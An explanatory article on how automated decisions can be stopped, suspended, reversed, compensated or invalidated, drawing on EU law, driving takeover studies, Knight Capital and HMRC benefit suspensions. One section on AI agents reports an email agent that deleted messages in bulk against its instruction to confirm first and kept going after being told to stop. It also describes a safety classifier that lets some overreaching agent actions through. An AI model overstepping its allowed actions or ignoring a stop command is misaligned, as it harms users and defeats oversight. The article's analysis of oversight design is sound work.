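# Overriding automated decisions: stopping, suspending, undoing, compensating and invalidating them

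## What it means to override an automated decision

An automated decision is a software output that settles something about a person, a transaction or a system and takes effect either by default or once someone acts on it. Insurers use such software to pay or refuse claims, welfare offices to stop benefits, brokers to place trades, and online platforms to take down posts. The software need not involve machine learning. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, also covers programs that follow fixed rules.

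Overriding a decision means replacing it, stopping it or setting it aside, with the authority to do so. How much an override can achieve depends largely on timing. A decision's effects are the changes it makes in the world or in someone's legal position, such as a payment that stops or a message that goes out. The time to effect is the interval between the decision and the first of those changes. A welfare office may announce a cut weeks ahead, which gives the claimant time to find a person who will read the file, but a broker's program may place a trade within a millisecond of deciding on it, too soon for the client to do the same.

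### One refused claim, stage by stage

Suppose a patient asks a health insurer to cover a knee operation, and the insurer uses a program to assess claims. The program compares the claim with the policy and the hospital's treatment codes, then records in a database that the operation is "not medically necessary". Nothing has happened to the patient yet. A claims handler can still correct a wrong code and run the claim again, and an engineer can change the program's threshold or switch the program off.

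The output becomes a decision when the insurer's process treats it as settling the claim. In some firms a clerk takes that step, and in others the next program does so automatically. Courts may place this point earlier than a firm would. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can already be an automated decision (Baum and Laux, 2026, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*).

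A person can reject an automated decision and leave the program running. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes several levels of such interventions. At the lowest level, a user rejects or modifies the decision in the current case. At higher levels, the user changes the data or rules, either for this case only or for a whole type of future case. In one of Herrmann's examples, a warehouse program reorders goods, and another system then picks the supplier and books the transport. Herrmann wants a person to be able to adjust the quantity or timing before the second system acts.

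A single fault can call for action on both individual decisions and the system as a whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example in which a transcription program makes more errors for some job applicants, so the evaluation program may misjudge them. The person handling an application ignores the evaluation and assesses the applicant unaided. The people who monitor the whole system can stop the evaluation program for everyone.

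The insurer's systems then execute the decision. The payment system closes the claim and the mail system sends a letter. Anyone who intervenes now has to deal with particular operations, such as by pulling the letter from the queue or reopening the claim. The first effect comes when the letter arrives and the patient has a refusal, a deadline for objecting and soon a bill from the hospital. Then she borrows money, or puts the operation off and gets worse. By this point, switching off the program helps only future claimants. The insurer can still address the effects by paying the claim with interest, and a court can still address the refusal's legal standing by declaring it invalid.

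Finally, other people and systems rely on the refusal. The hospital sells the unpaid bill to a debt collector, the collector reports a default to a credit bureau, and the insurer's renewal software treats the refusal as part of the patient's history. None of this changes if a claims handler corrects only the original database entry.

### Effects and validity

Neutralising an automated decision means preventing or removing its effects, or ending its validity. Either can happen without the other.

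Suppose the insurer pays the hospital as a gesture of goodwill but writes that it still considers the refusal correct. The patient no longer has to pay the bill, but the refusal still stands, and the insurer can cite it when she claims for the other knee.

Suppose instead that the insurer pays nothing, and two years later a court declares the refusal void. The patient has still spent two years with a bad knee, and the default stays on her credit file until someone has it removed. When an organisation reports that it has "overridden" a decision, readers learn little unless it also says whether it stopped, suspended, undid, compensated for or invalidated the decision.

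### Six ways to deal with a decision

*Real-time interruption* stops a decision, or the system making it, before or while the effects occur. Stopping a whole system requires a safe state, a condition chosen and tested in advance in which the stopped system does no further harm. *Suspension* temporarily withholds a decision's effects without settling whether the decision stands. *Documented non-intervention* is an authorised person's recorded choice, after review, to take no action on an output or to let a decision run.

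The remaining ways apply once a decision has had effects that need repair. *Rollback* restores the state that existed before the decision took effect. A *compensating action* is a new action, such as a refund or a correction notice, that offsets an effect nobody can undo exactly. *Retrospective invalidation* declares after the fact that a decision is not, or never was, valid, so people must reconsider whatever depends on it.

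| Way | When it is available | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time interruption | From the output until the last effect; most useful before the first | Whether the effects occur, or whether the system goes on deciding | Effects that came before the stop; the validity of earlier decisions |
| Suspension | After the decision, while some effects are still to come | The timing of those effects | The decision, still unsettled; the costs of waiting |
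| Documented non-intervention | Whenever an authorised person reviews an output or a decision | The record; the outcome too, if the output needed someone to act on it | Everything that happens by default |
| Rollback | After the first effect, while a usable earlier state survives | The state of the file, account or system | Whatever has already left the system, such as a letter; sometimes the decision's validity |
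| Compensating action | After an effect, sometimes years after | How much of the loss the affected person still bears | The original effect as a historical fact; the decision's validity, unless someone also withdraws it |
| Retrospective invalidation | After the decision, within any legal time limit | The decision's legal standing, and the basis for whatever rests on it | Practical effects, until someone reverses or compensates them |

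Rollback and compensation are the hardest to tell apart in practice. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes them for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. Clearing a draft text field is reversible. Sending a mistaken notification is "compensatable", because the agent can send a cancellation. Completing a financial settlement or deleting an account's archives is irreversible.

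According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), whether an action can be undone depends on the recovery mechanisms available to the person or program taking it. An agent's edit to a private file may be recoverable from a saved copy, but restoring that copy can erase what a colleague has written since. An action that can be compensated for later may still do serious harm first. Reopening the knee claim within the hour is a rollback, while paying it with interest after the patient has taken out a loan is compensation, which does not make up for the months she spent walking badly.

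### Consent and correction

People who write about automation use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely, but Baum and Laux define them by cause and effect. They say a person is in the loop, or a "gate", if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop, or a "switch", if the process produces decisions by default but the person can step in to prevent, modify or override a decision, or the process itself.

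The practical difference between an approval gate and a veto window is what happens if the person does nothing. With an approval gate, the decision takes effect only once someone consents, while with a veto window it takes effect unless someone objects within a limited time. A well-known scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) places the two arrangements at adjacent levels, five and six. Baum and Laux object that the scale shows only one more step between those levels, although the person's role changes in kind.

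If an insurer requires a doctor to sign every refusal before it goes out, it is using an approval gate. If refusals go out at midnight unless a claims handler pulls them, it is using a veto window. On a busy day, unsigned refusals pile up under the first system, while unread ones go out under the second. An approval gate is usually safer for a payment or a deletion, because it guards against harm from acting. Whether it is safer for a patient is less clear, because the harm comes from inaction, and she receives no money while her file waits for a signature.

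Requiring a person to approve a decision does not guarantee that they think about it. On Baum and Laux's definitions, someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. The EDPS goes further, saying that if operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

A person's role also depends on the process being considered. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for any driver to correct, though someone can set its sensitivity beforehand.

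They sort correction by time as well:

- *Synchronous*: the person can intervene before the particular output takes effect. Elapsed time is irrelevant here. If the insurer holds each day's refusals for an evening review and only then releases them, the reviewer is still correcting synchronously, with a delay.
- *Asynchronous*: the person goes through logs or audits periodically and then adjusts the settings or has the system retrained, so the correction reaches later decisions.
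- *Anticipatory*: the person sets limits before the system operates, for instance that it may never refuse emergency care, and revises them in the light of how it behaves.

Of these modes, only synchronous correction can alter a given decision. Rollback, compensating action and retrospective invalidation, which make up half of the table, fit none of the modes. They deal with a particular decision after its effects have begun, when it is too late for synchronous correction, and the other modes don't act on particular decisions. Baum and Laux consider only systems in operation and leave out audits after the fact, so this is a limit of scope more than a mistake. One can also treat the reversal as a new decision that an official or judge has to make, which puts that person in the loop of a second process.

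The timing of an override matters most when nobody can reverse the decision's effect. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) considers agents that email outsiders, move money or change live databases. If the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights would be unacceptable, reviewing the agent's actions afterwards is not enough, and its operator needs a way to intervene in real time, such as confirmation prompts.

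### What EU law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers overriding for "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by use and by type of product. Providers must supply these systems in a form that gives the people assigned to oversee them certain powers, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under paragraph 4(d), in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Under 4(e), they must be able to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

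So 4(d) applies to a single decision and 4(e) to the system. As worded, neither covers effects that have already occurred or a decision's legal standing. Reversing an output does not return the money, and the duty to return it has to come from other law. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists what 4(e) leaves open even about stopping, including who may stop the system, when, what counts as a safe state and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The EU is still ahead of most lawmakers on this. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed from the United States, Europe and Asia contain binding stopping requirements.

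Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring people on the loop who are prepared and equipped to intervene. This reading fits paragraph 4 well, but paragraph 5 is stricter about remote biometric identification. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

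Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people still have at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

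Adding a person to a decision has different consequences under the GDPR and the AI Act. Under the GDPR, a person with a real say can mean that the decision is no longer "based solely" on automated processing. Under the AI Act, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which had been due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Under the amended Article 113, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

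Even then, the refused knee claim may fall outside Article 14. EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance supervisor, says the high-risk uses in insurance are risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Arthur Cox describes these as the only high-risk entry specific to insurance and adds that other uses remain under existing insurance law. A program that only decides whether to pay a claim neither assesses risk nor sets prices, so a private insurer's duty to let someone override it would have to come from insurance law, the GDPR or the policy itself.

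## Stopping a decision before or while it takes effect

A person can interrupt an automated decision only if the whole intervention fits into the time to effect. They have to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to respond, decide to intervene and act, and then the system itself needs time to halt:

*notice + understand + decide + act + halt < time to effect*

If the left side is longer, the first effect occurs anyway and the stop can only prevent later ones.

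### Three cases with numbers

An insurer's program approves the same hospital bill twice at 4 p.m. The payment file goes to the bank at 2 a.m., so the time to effect is ten hours. An exception report reaches a claims handler at 5 p.m. She spends 20 minutes comparing the bills, 10 minutes getting a supervisor's agreement and 5 minutes pulling the second payment, and the payment system takes 15 minutes to rebuild the file. Including the hour before the report arrived, stopping the payment takes 110 minutes, which leaves more than eight hours to spare. If the report came out at 8 the next morning, noticing the error would take 16 hours, and the money would already have been gone for six hours. A quicker claims handler wouldn't help in that case, and the insurer would have to run the report earlier or send the file later.

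Drivers of partly automated cars have much less time to intervene. When the car meets a situation it cannot handle, it signals the driver to take over. The time budget is how long the car would take to reach the obstacle at its current speed. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. These times run from the signal, or the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. They therefore include every part of the sum except the time the car needs to slow down. The mean of the averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

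At 100 km/h, a driver given seven seconds' warning is 194 metres from the obstacle. With the average takeover time, the car travels 76 metres before the driver brakes and another 55 during a hard stop (at 7 m/s²), so it stops more than 60 metres short. Holding a phone or other device adds 1.33 seconds on average, which cuts the margin to about 27 metres. A driver who takes much more than five seconds to respond and only brakes will hit the obstacle.

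Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) point out in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that takeover times are skewed, with a fair number of people taking far longer than the mean. They want carmakers to set the budget as a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies they compared, researchers recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these left a buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

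Almost all of Zhang and colleagues' studies used simulators, and takeover times in real cars can differ substantially. Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time, which uses up part of any extra warning. In experiments that compared a long time budget with a short one, the long budget added 1.35 seconds to the average takeover.

A trading program's order may reach an exchange and execute within a millisecond. The shortest average time in Zhang and colleagues' data, 0.69 seconds, is 690 times as long, so no alarm would let a person stop that order. Another program can check the order before it leaves the firm, and a person can stop later orders.

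### Designing the stop

An approval gate always leaves the reviewer time to intervene, because the decision doesn't take effect until they approve it, but the review delays the decision. With a veto window, the organisation has to make the window longer than the slowest realistic intervention, including one that begins on a Saturday night.

Sometimes an action cannot wait for human approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a framework for AI in software security that compares how long an action can wait with how long a competent person needs to review it. If the review would take too long, the organisation cannot require approval for each action and has to either let the system act within set limits or leave the action unautomated.

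The next choice is what the stop covers. If an AI agent is emailing 300 customers payment reminders that state the wrong amounts, stopping only the current message lets the rest go out. Ending the run may still leave a hundred messages in the mail server's queue, and a scheduler may treat the job as failed and restart it an hour later. If the agent has passed half the list to a second agent, the second agent will keep sending. Shutting down the mail server stops all these reminders, but it also blocks unrelated email such as password resets. Whoever designs the stop has to trace every place where work can wait or start again.

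Some trading software lets users choose how much to stop. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a vendor's help page, describes a screen for cancelling open orders by account, trader, contract or algorithm. Users can also limit the cancellation to buy orders or to the current day's orders. They then have to confirm, which guards against cancelling the wrong orders but delays the cancellation.

Some actions will already be under way when the stop command arrives. For each kind, the designer has to choose whether to let it finish, cancel it or cut it off halfway. Cutting it off can be the worst option. A transfer might debit one account without crediting the other, an error that either completing or cancelling it would have avoided. Databases prevent this by treating both entries as one transaction, which either completes or changes nothing. Without this protection, it is often safer to let the current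 step finish and not start the next.

The system also needs a safe state to end up in. Machine builders have had a vocabulary for this for a long time. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- *Category 0* removes power from the moving parts at once, and the machine comes to rest however it may.
- *Category 1* keeps the power on while the machine makes a controlled stop, and then removes it.
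- *Category 2* makes a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Cutting the power can be dangerous. A heavy drum may spin on for a minute if its motor can no longer brake it, and an electromagnet carrying scrap steel drops its load. The standard permits category 0 or category 1 for emergency stops, and the machine's builder chooses between them by assessing the risks. Category 2 suits an ordinary pause, such as one in which a robot arm must keep holding a part.

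Software has rough equivalents: killing a process outright, finishing the current transaction before shutting down, and pausing with data and connections intact. The difference matters for a car on a motorway, because if the automation just switched off, nobody would be steering. The car may instead slow down while it waits for the driver to take over.

### Interventions that let the system resume

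Many problems need a milder response than a shutdown. Herrmann distinguishes an emergency stop, which may require an awkward restart, from an intervention that changes the system's behaviour for a limited time or a single case. After such an intervention, the system returns to normal and signals that it has done so. His six levels of intervention cover both continuous processes and decisions on individual cases.

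| Level | What the person does | Example from a continuous process | Example from case decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts, then lets the system resume | Pauses automatic parking until some children have passed | Delays an order of goods until a storm is over |
| 2 | Takes control or modifies the outcome | Drives past a construction site by hand | Enters the special requirements of an emergency |
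| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for now | Lowers the speed on a scenic road | Takes certain goods off priority handling |
| 4 | Changes them to see what happens | Raises an alarm threshold to test whether the alarm was needed | Avoids a route to see whether another is faster |
| 5 | Changes them for a future period or type of case | Reduces watering for several days | Delays certain orders until a supplier updates its warranties |
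| 6 | Intervenes in several linked processes | Postpones several household appliances until the sun is back | Holds an order until a court rules, though other deliveries depend on it |

The levels rise with mental effort, by which Herrmann mainly means the amount of planning involved. He derived them from a psychological theory of how people regulate their actions and did not test them on users. If the ranking is right, higher-level interventions use up more of the time available to intervene, because they need more planning. A driver with five seconds can brake or take the wheel, but has no time to experiment with thresholds.

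### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One morning its order router ran out of control for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes the failure in detail in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

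The router, SMARS, split "parent" orders into "child" orders for the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the market had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and no second technician checked the work. On 1 August, from about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The firm could have found the fault in the hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30 and the runaway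 trading began.

After the market opened, 212 parent orders activated Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router. Knight made over 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second, in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

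Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building as soon as the market opened. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. The main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. Under heavy volume, it fell behind and showed inaccurate figures. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

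They therefore searched for the fault while the router went on trading. One attempted fix was to undo the latest change, which is a reasonable first guess when software fails. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and incoming orders then activated the old Power Peg code on those servers too, making the problem worse.

Knight lost time after noticing the problem because its staff tried to diagnose the fault before disconnecting the router. To disconnect it, they needed to know only that it was making trades nobody had asked for. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, so even a needless disconnection would probably have cost little by comparison. One trading group at the firm already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in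 its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Kill functions in trading

In the EU, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader, trading desk or client, behind each order. Without that information, it would struggle to cancel only the faulty orders.

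According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, a firm's kill function may combine switches and procedures across several systems, as long as a single decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset.

If the firm's own connection has failed, the trading venue can delete its orders for it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), venues operate their own kill function, which they use when a member is technically unable to delete its orders and asks them to do so. They also use it on erroneous duplicate orders and after a suspension.

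Cancelling unexecuted orders alone would not have helped Knight much. Most of the harm came from trades that had already gone through, which only a venue could cancel, and only in limited circumstances. The router would also have kept sending new orders. Article 15(3) of the European Commission's regulation on trading firms is more relevant because it requires an automatic limit on how many times an algorithm may repeat a strategy. When the limit is reached, the trading system shuts off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

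An automatic limit matters because alerts are slow compared with automated trading. The regulation allows monitoring systems up to five seconds to raise an alert, which at Knight's average rate would be about 7,400 trades. The rules also address slow monitoring by requiring firms to test their systems every year at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months, the sort of load under which Knight's tool fell behind.

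An abrupt stop can do damage here too. If a firm has bought shares and then withdraws its order to sell a contract that would offset their risk, it is left exposed. If a large dealer pulls all its offers at once, other traders have fewer people to trade with. The regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and ESMA recommends gradual procedures. The nearest equivalent in machinery is a category 1 stop.

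In February 2026, ESMA (2026) issued a briefing to national authorities on areas where their supervision had diverged, including the checks firms run before sending an order.

### Stopping AI agents

AI agents usually give people more time to intervene than trading programs do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026.

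By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

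That is plausible, but other explanations also fit the curves. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Nearly all the work was programming, where people can test the results. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions in those few months was a heavy user, so the figures may partly reflect differences between heavy and lighter users.

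A high interruption rate also does not show that people interrupt *in time*. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the most common case, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. These look more like attempts to guide the agent than emergency stops. The study did not measure how often users stopped the agent after it had done damage.

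Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, wrote on X in February 2026 that she had asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, to go through her email and confirm with her before acting. It started deleting messages in bulk. She told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer and shut it down. She said the inbox was so large that the agent had condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction to confirm first.

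Yue noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do while there was still email to save. Her instruction to stop failed because it was one more message for the agent to interpret. A control outside the agent, such as one that ends the process or withdraws its access to the mailbox, would not have depended on how the agent responded, but she could not reach one from her phone. Ghanem calls for an outside halt of this kind in case an attacker has corrupted a system's internal checks, but in Yue's case a full inbox was enough to make them fail.

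Agents can also stop themselves. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Like the car's takeover request, such a pause means the person does not have to notice the problem unaided. It helps only if the agent detects its own uncertainty, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Limits authorised in advance

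When a system acts too fast for anyone to intervene, a person can still decide beforehand what it may do. Ghanem calls this an "action envelope", a class of actions, with bounds, that an accountable person approves in advance. The system carries out actions inside the envelope at full speed, and people audit a sample afterwards. Actions outside it must wait for approval, and if they cannot wait, the system may not take them.

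An action qualifies for the envelope if the organisation can reverse it soon enough to tolerate a mistake. A security program may block a suspicious internet address on its own if the block expires automatically, because a wrongly blocked customer then regains access even if nobody notices the error. It may cut a live server off from the network only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. Otherwise a person has to approve the action. Only a person may change the envelope.

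Ghanem does not apply this consistently. The table that assigns actions to levels of autonomy also lets an urgent action run without approval if an independent check can verify it, even when nobody can reverse it. This is riskier than it looks, because a check covers only the errors its designers thought of, while a reversal works whatever the error was. Financial regulators do accept advance limits on trades that firms cannot simply reverse. These limits cap the size of the loss, which is weaker protection, and they make sense mainly because the alternative is to give up trading at that speed.

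Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in daily use that limits what an AI agent may do unchecked. The agent may read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check, because the user can review the edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. Riskier actions, such as shell commands or changes outside the project, go to a second AI model that allows or blocks each one before it runs. That model receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

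The second model replaces approval by users, who accepted 93% of the permission requests they saw. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and the model let 17% through. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

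### The cost of false stops

Any mechanism that stops harmful actions will also stop some harmless ones. The Anthropic model works in two stages. In tests, the first stage, a quick filter instructed to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage, which reasons about whatever the filter flags, cut the false stops to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

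Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. At those rates, the filter alone would wrongly stop about 850 actions and catch nine of the ten dangerous ones. Both stages together would wrongly stop about 40 and catch eight. Using the filter alone would therefore catch one more dangerous action but wrongly stop about 800 more harmless ones. The test included only 52 dangerous cases, so the true tradeoff could be quite different. The extra stops might be justified for an agent that can delete a customer database, but hardly for one that tidies up a hobby project.

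How much a stop disrupts work also depends on what happens next. In auto mode, a wrongly blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so the block adds only one retry. Because this would also let a misbehaving agent keep trying, the system halts the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in total and calls the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

Drivers may ignore or switch off a safety system that intervenes when they see no need, and so lose its protection. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may take an early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it. Herrmann describes truck drivers whose emergency braking assistant brakes needlessly when cars merge in front of them. Some switch it off at motorway entrances and forget to switch it back on, so they don't have it when traffic ahead does stop. He proposes a button that suspends the assistant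 for a preset time, after which it switches back on and the driver is notified. He adds that if drivers press the button at every entrance, the manufacturer should change how the assistant behaves there.

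## Suspending a decision while it is checked

Someone who stops a decision in time may not yet know whether it was wrong. Suspending the decision lets them find out before it takes effect.

### What an organisation can suspend

Suppose an insurer's program ends a customer's home insurance because she failed to mention an earlier flood claim. She writes that the house's previous owner made the claim. The insurer can suspend this one decision while it checks. If the program relied on a database that mixes up owners, the insurer can suspend every decision that used the database. If nobody knows which decisions the error affects, the insurer can suspend the program and have staff decide new cases.

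Whichever it suspends, the insurer has to settle several things, preferably before the first complaint arrives:

- *Trigger*: what starts the suspension, such as an objection, a warning from a monitoring system or a change in the facts.
- *Authority*: who may order it. A claims handler might suspend one decision, while suspending the program takes a manager.
- *Interim state*: what applies in the meantime. Here the customer stays insured and keeps paying her premium.
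- *Time limit*: how long the suspension may last, say 14 days.
- *Review*: who checks the decision and against what. An underwriter might look up when the house changed hands.
- *Ending*: whether the insurer releases the decision, so that it takes effect, or cancels it.

The time limit also needs a default outcome in case it expires before the review is finished. If the decision takes effect, the customer loses her insurance because the insurer was slow. Letting the decision lapse instead makes the insurer bear the consequences of its delay and gives it a reason to finish on time.

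### Why suspension can neutralise a decision

While the insurer's decision is on hold for 14 days, the customer's house remains insured, so if it burns down on the tenth day, the insurer pays. Because the only harm in the decision was the loss of insurance, she is as well protected during the hold as if the insurer had cancelled the decision on the first day.

Suspending a decision protects the customer during the review only if the suspension covers every effect of the decision. If an insurer's program has cancelled a customer's policy and already reported her to an industry database, other insurers may turn her away during the review. Interest on a disputed debt may keep growing, or the deadline for an appeal may keep running. Even when the suspension covers every effect, a customer who fears losing her insurance may pay for a second policy. A short time limit on the review reduces that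 cost, but the uncertainty remains until the decision is final.

### When the delay does the harm

The argument also depends on the person being able to wait without hardship. Child benefit is a weekly payment to families living in the UK. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, looked for claimants who had moved abroad (National Audit Office, *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*, 2026). The Home Office matched claimants with airline passenger records. If a match suggested a long absence, HMRC stopped the payments at once and gave the claimant a month to prove that they lived in the UK.

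HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, decided to suspend payments. But staff were opening up to 5,200 cases a week, and HMRC had dropped an initial check of employment records, so many suspensions were based on little more than the match with passenger records. Those records included cancelled trips and omitted return journeys by ferry or across the Irish land border. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* reported on a mother who lost her payments after five days in New York.

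HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By late July 2026 it had found about 14,400 of them eligible and 9,300 ineligible, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, Marks (2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants were eligible.

The insurer in the earlier example suspended a decision against its customer, so she kept her insurance during the review. HMRC suspended payments, leaving claimants without money until they had proved their case. It later backdated payments for those it found eligible, but by then some had told reporters about money trouble and stress.

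HMRC took its 2024 pilot, in which 61% of the claimants it investigated were ineligible, as support for stopping payments immediately. At that rate, if all claimants receive the same amount and all checks take equally long, HMRC withholds £61 of every £100 correctly and £39 wrongly. Stopping payments during the check is then better only if wrongly withholding a pound does less than about 1.6 times as much harm as wrongly paying one. That is doubtful for families who depend on the money, though HMRC may struggle to recover overpayments from people abroad. In the 2025 exercise, by contrast, about 61% of the claimants turned out to be eligible, so HMRC stopped payments to more people wrongly than correctly. It may still have withheld more money correctly than wrongly, because ineligible cases generally took longer to settle.

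Since March 2026, HMRC has given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it stops paying. Giving the 9,300 ineligible claimants that extra month in 2025 would have cost roughly £1.1 million, at the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for one child. HMRC estimates that the exercise saved £60 million. It reinstated 5,327 payments after a simplified employment check that it could have run before stopping them. It had dropped the original check because the project's temporary staff lacked the experience for it.

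Late payment does not help a patient who needed treatment sooner. Suppose an insurer's program refuses to cover a cancer drug that a patient must start within two weeks, and the insurer suspends the refusal for a 30-day review. The suspension alone does not get the patient the drug, so the insurer would have to approve it provisionally to keep the refusal from delaying treatment. If the refusal proves correct, the insurer will have paid for a few weeks of treatment that it did not have to cover.

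A hold can also last until the claimant gives up. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply. Claimants who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, and some described having to send many bank statements or medical records. An eligible parent who gave up would presumably count among the 9,300 ineligible claimants. HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone and gave them four more weeks to reply. It settled 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December, but it could not tell the auditors the average time it took to restart payments.

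Whether suspending a decision neutralises it depends on what situation applies during the review and who bears the burden of that situation. There is a good case for placing the burden on the organisation, because it can spread the burden over many cases and controls how long the review takes. The case is weaker when waiting endangers other people, as it would if an authority had to let a dangerous driver keep driving during an appeal.

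### Suspension by default in German law

Under section 80 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure (VwGO), objecting to an official decision or asking a court to annul it normally suspends the decision, so the authority bears the burden of any delay. The term in the English translation from the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection is "suspensive effect". If an authority withdraws a restaurant's licence and the owner objects in time, usually within a month, she can stay open unless an exception applies. Section 80 does not distinguish between decisions by officials and decisions by software.

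German lawyers disagree about whether an objection suspends the decision's validity or only its enforcement. The Federal Administrative Court holds that the decision remains valid but that the authority may not act on it.

The exceptions cover cases in which waiting could be costly for the public or for someone else:

- demands for taxes, fees and costs
- police orders that cannot wait
- cases named in other statutes, such as some challenges by third parties to investment projects
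- decisions that the authority orders to take effect immediately, in the public interest or in the overriding interest of someone involved

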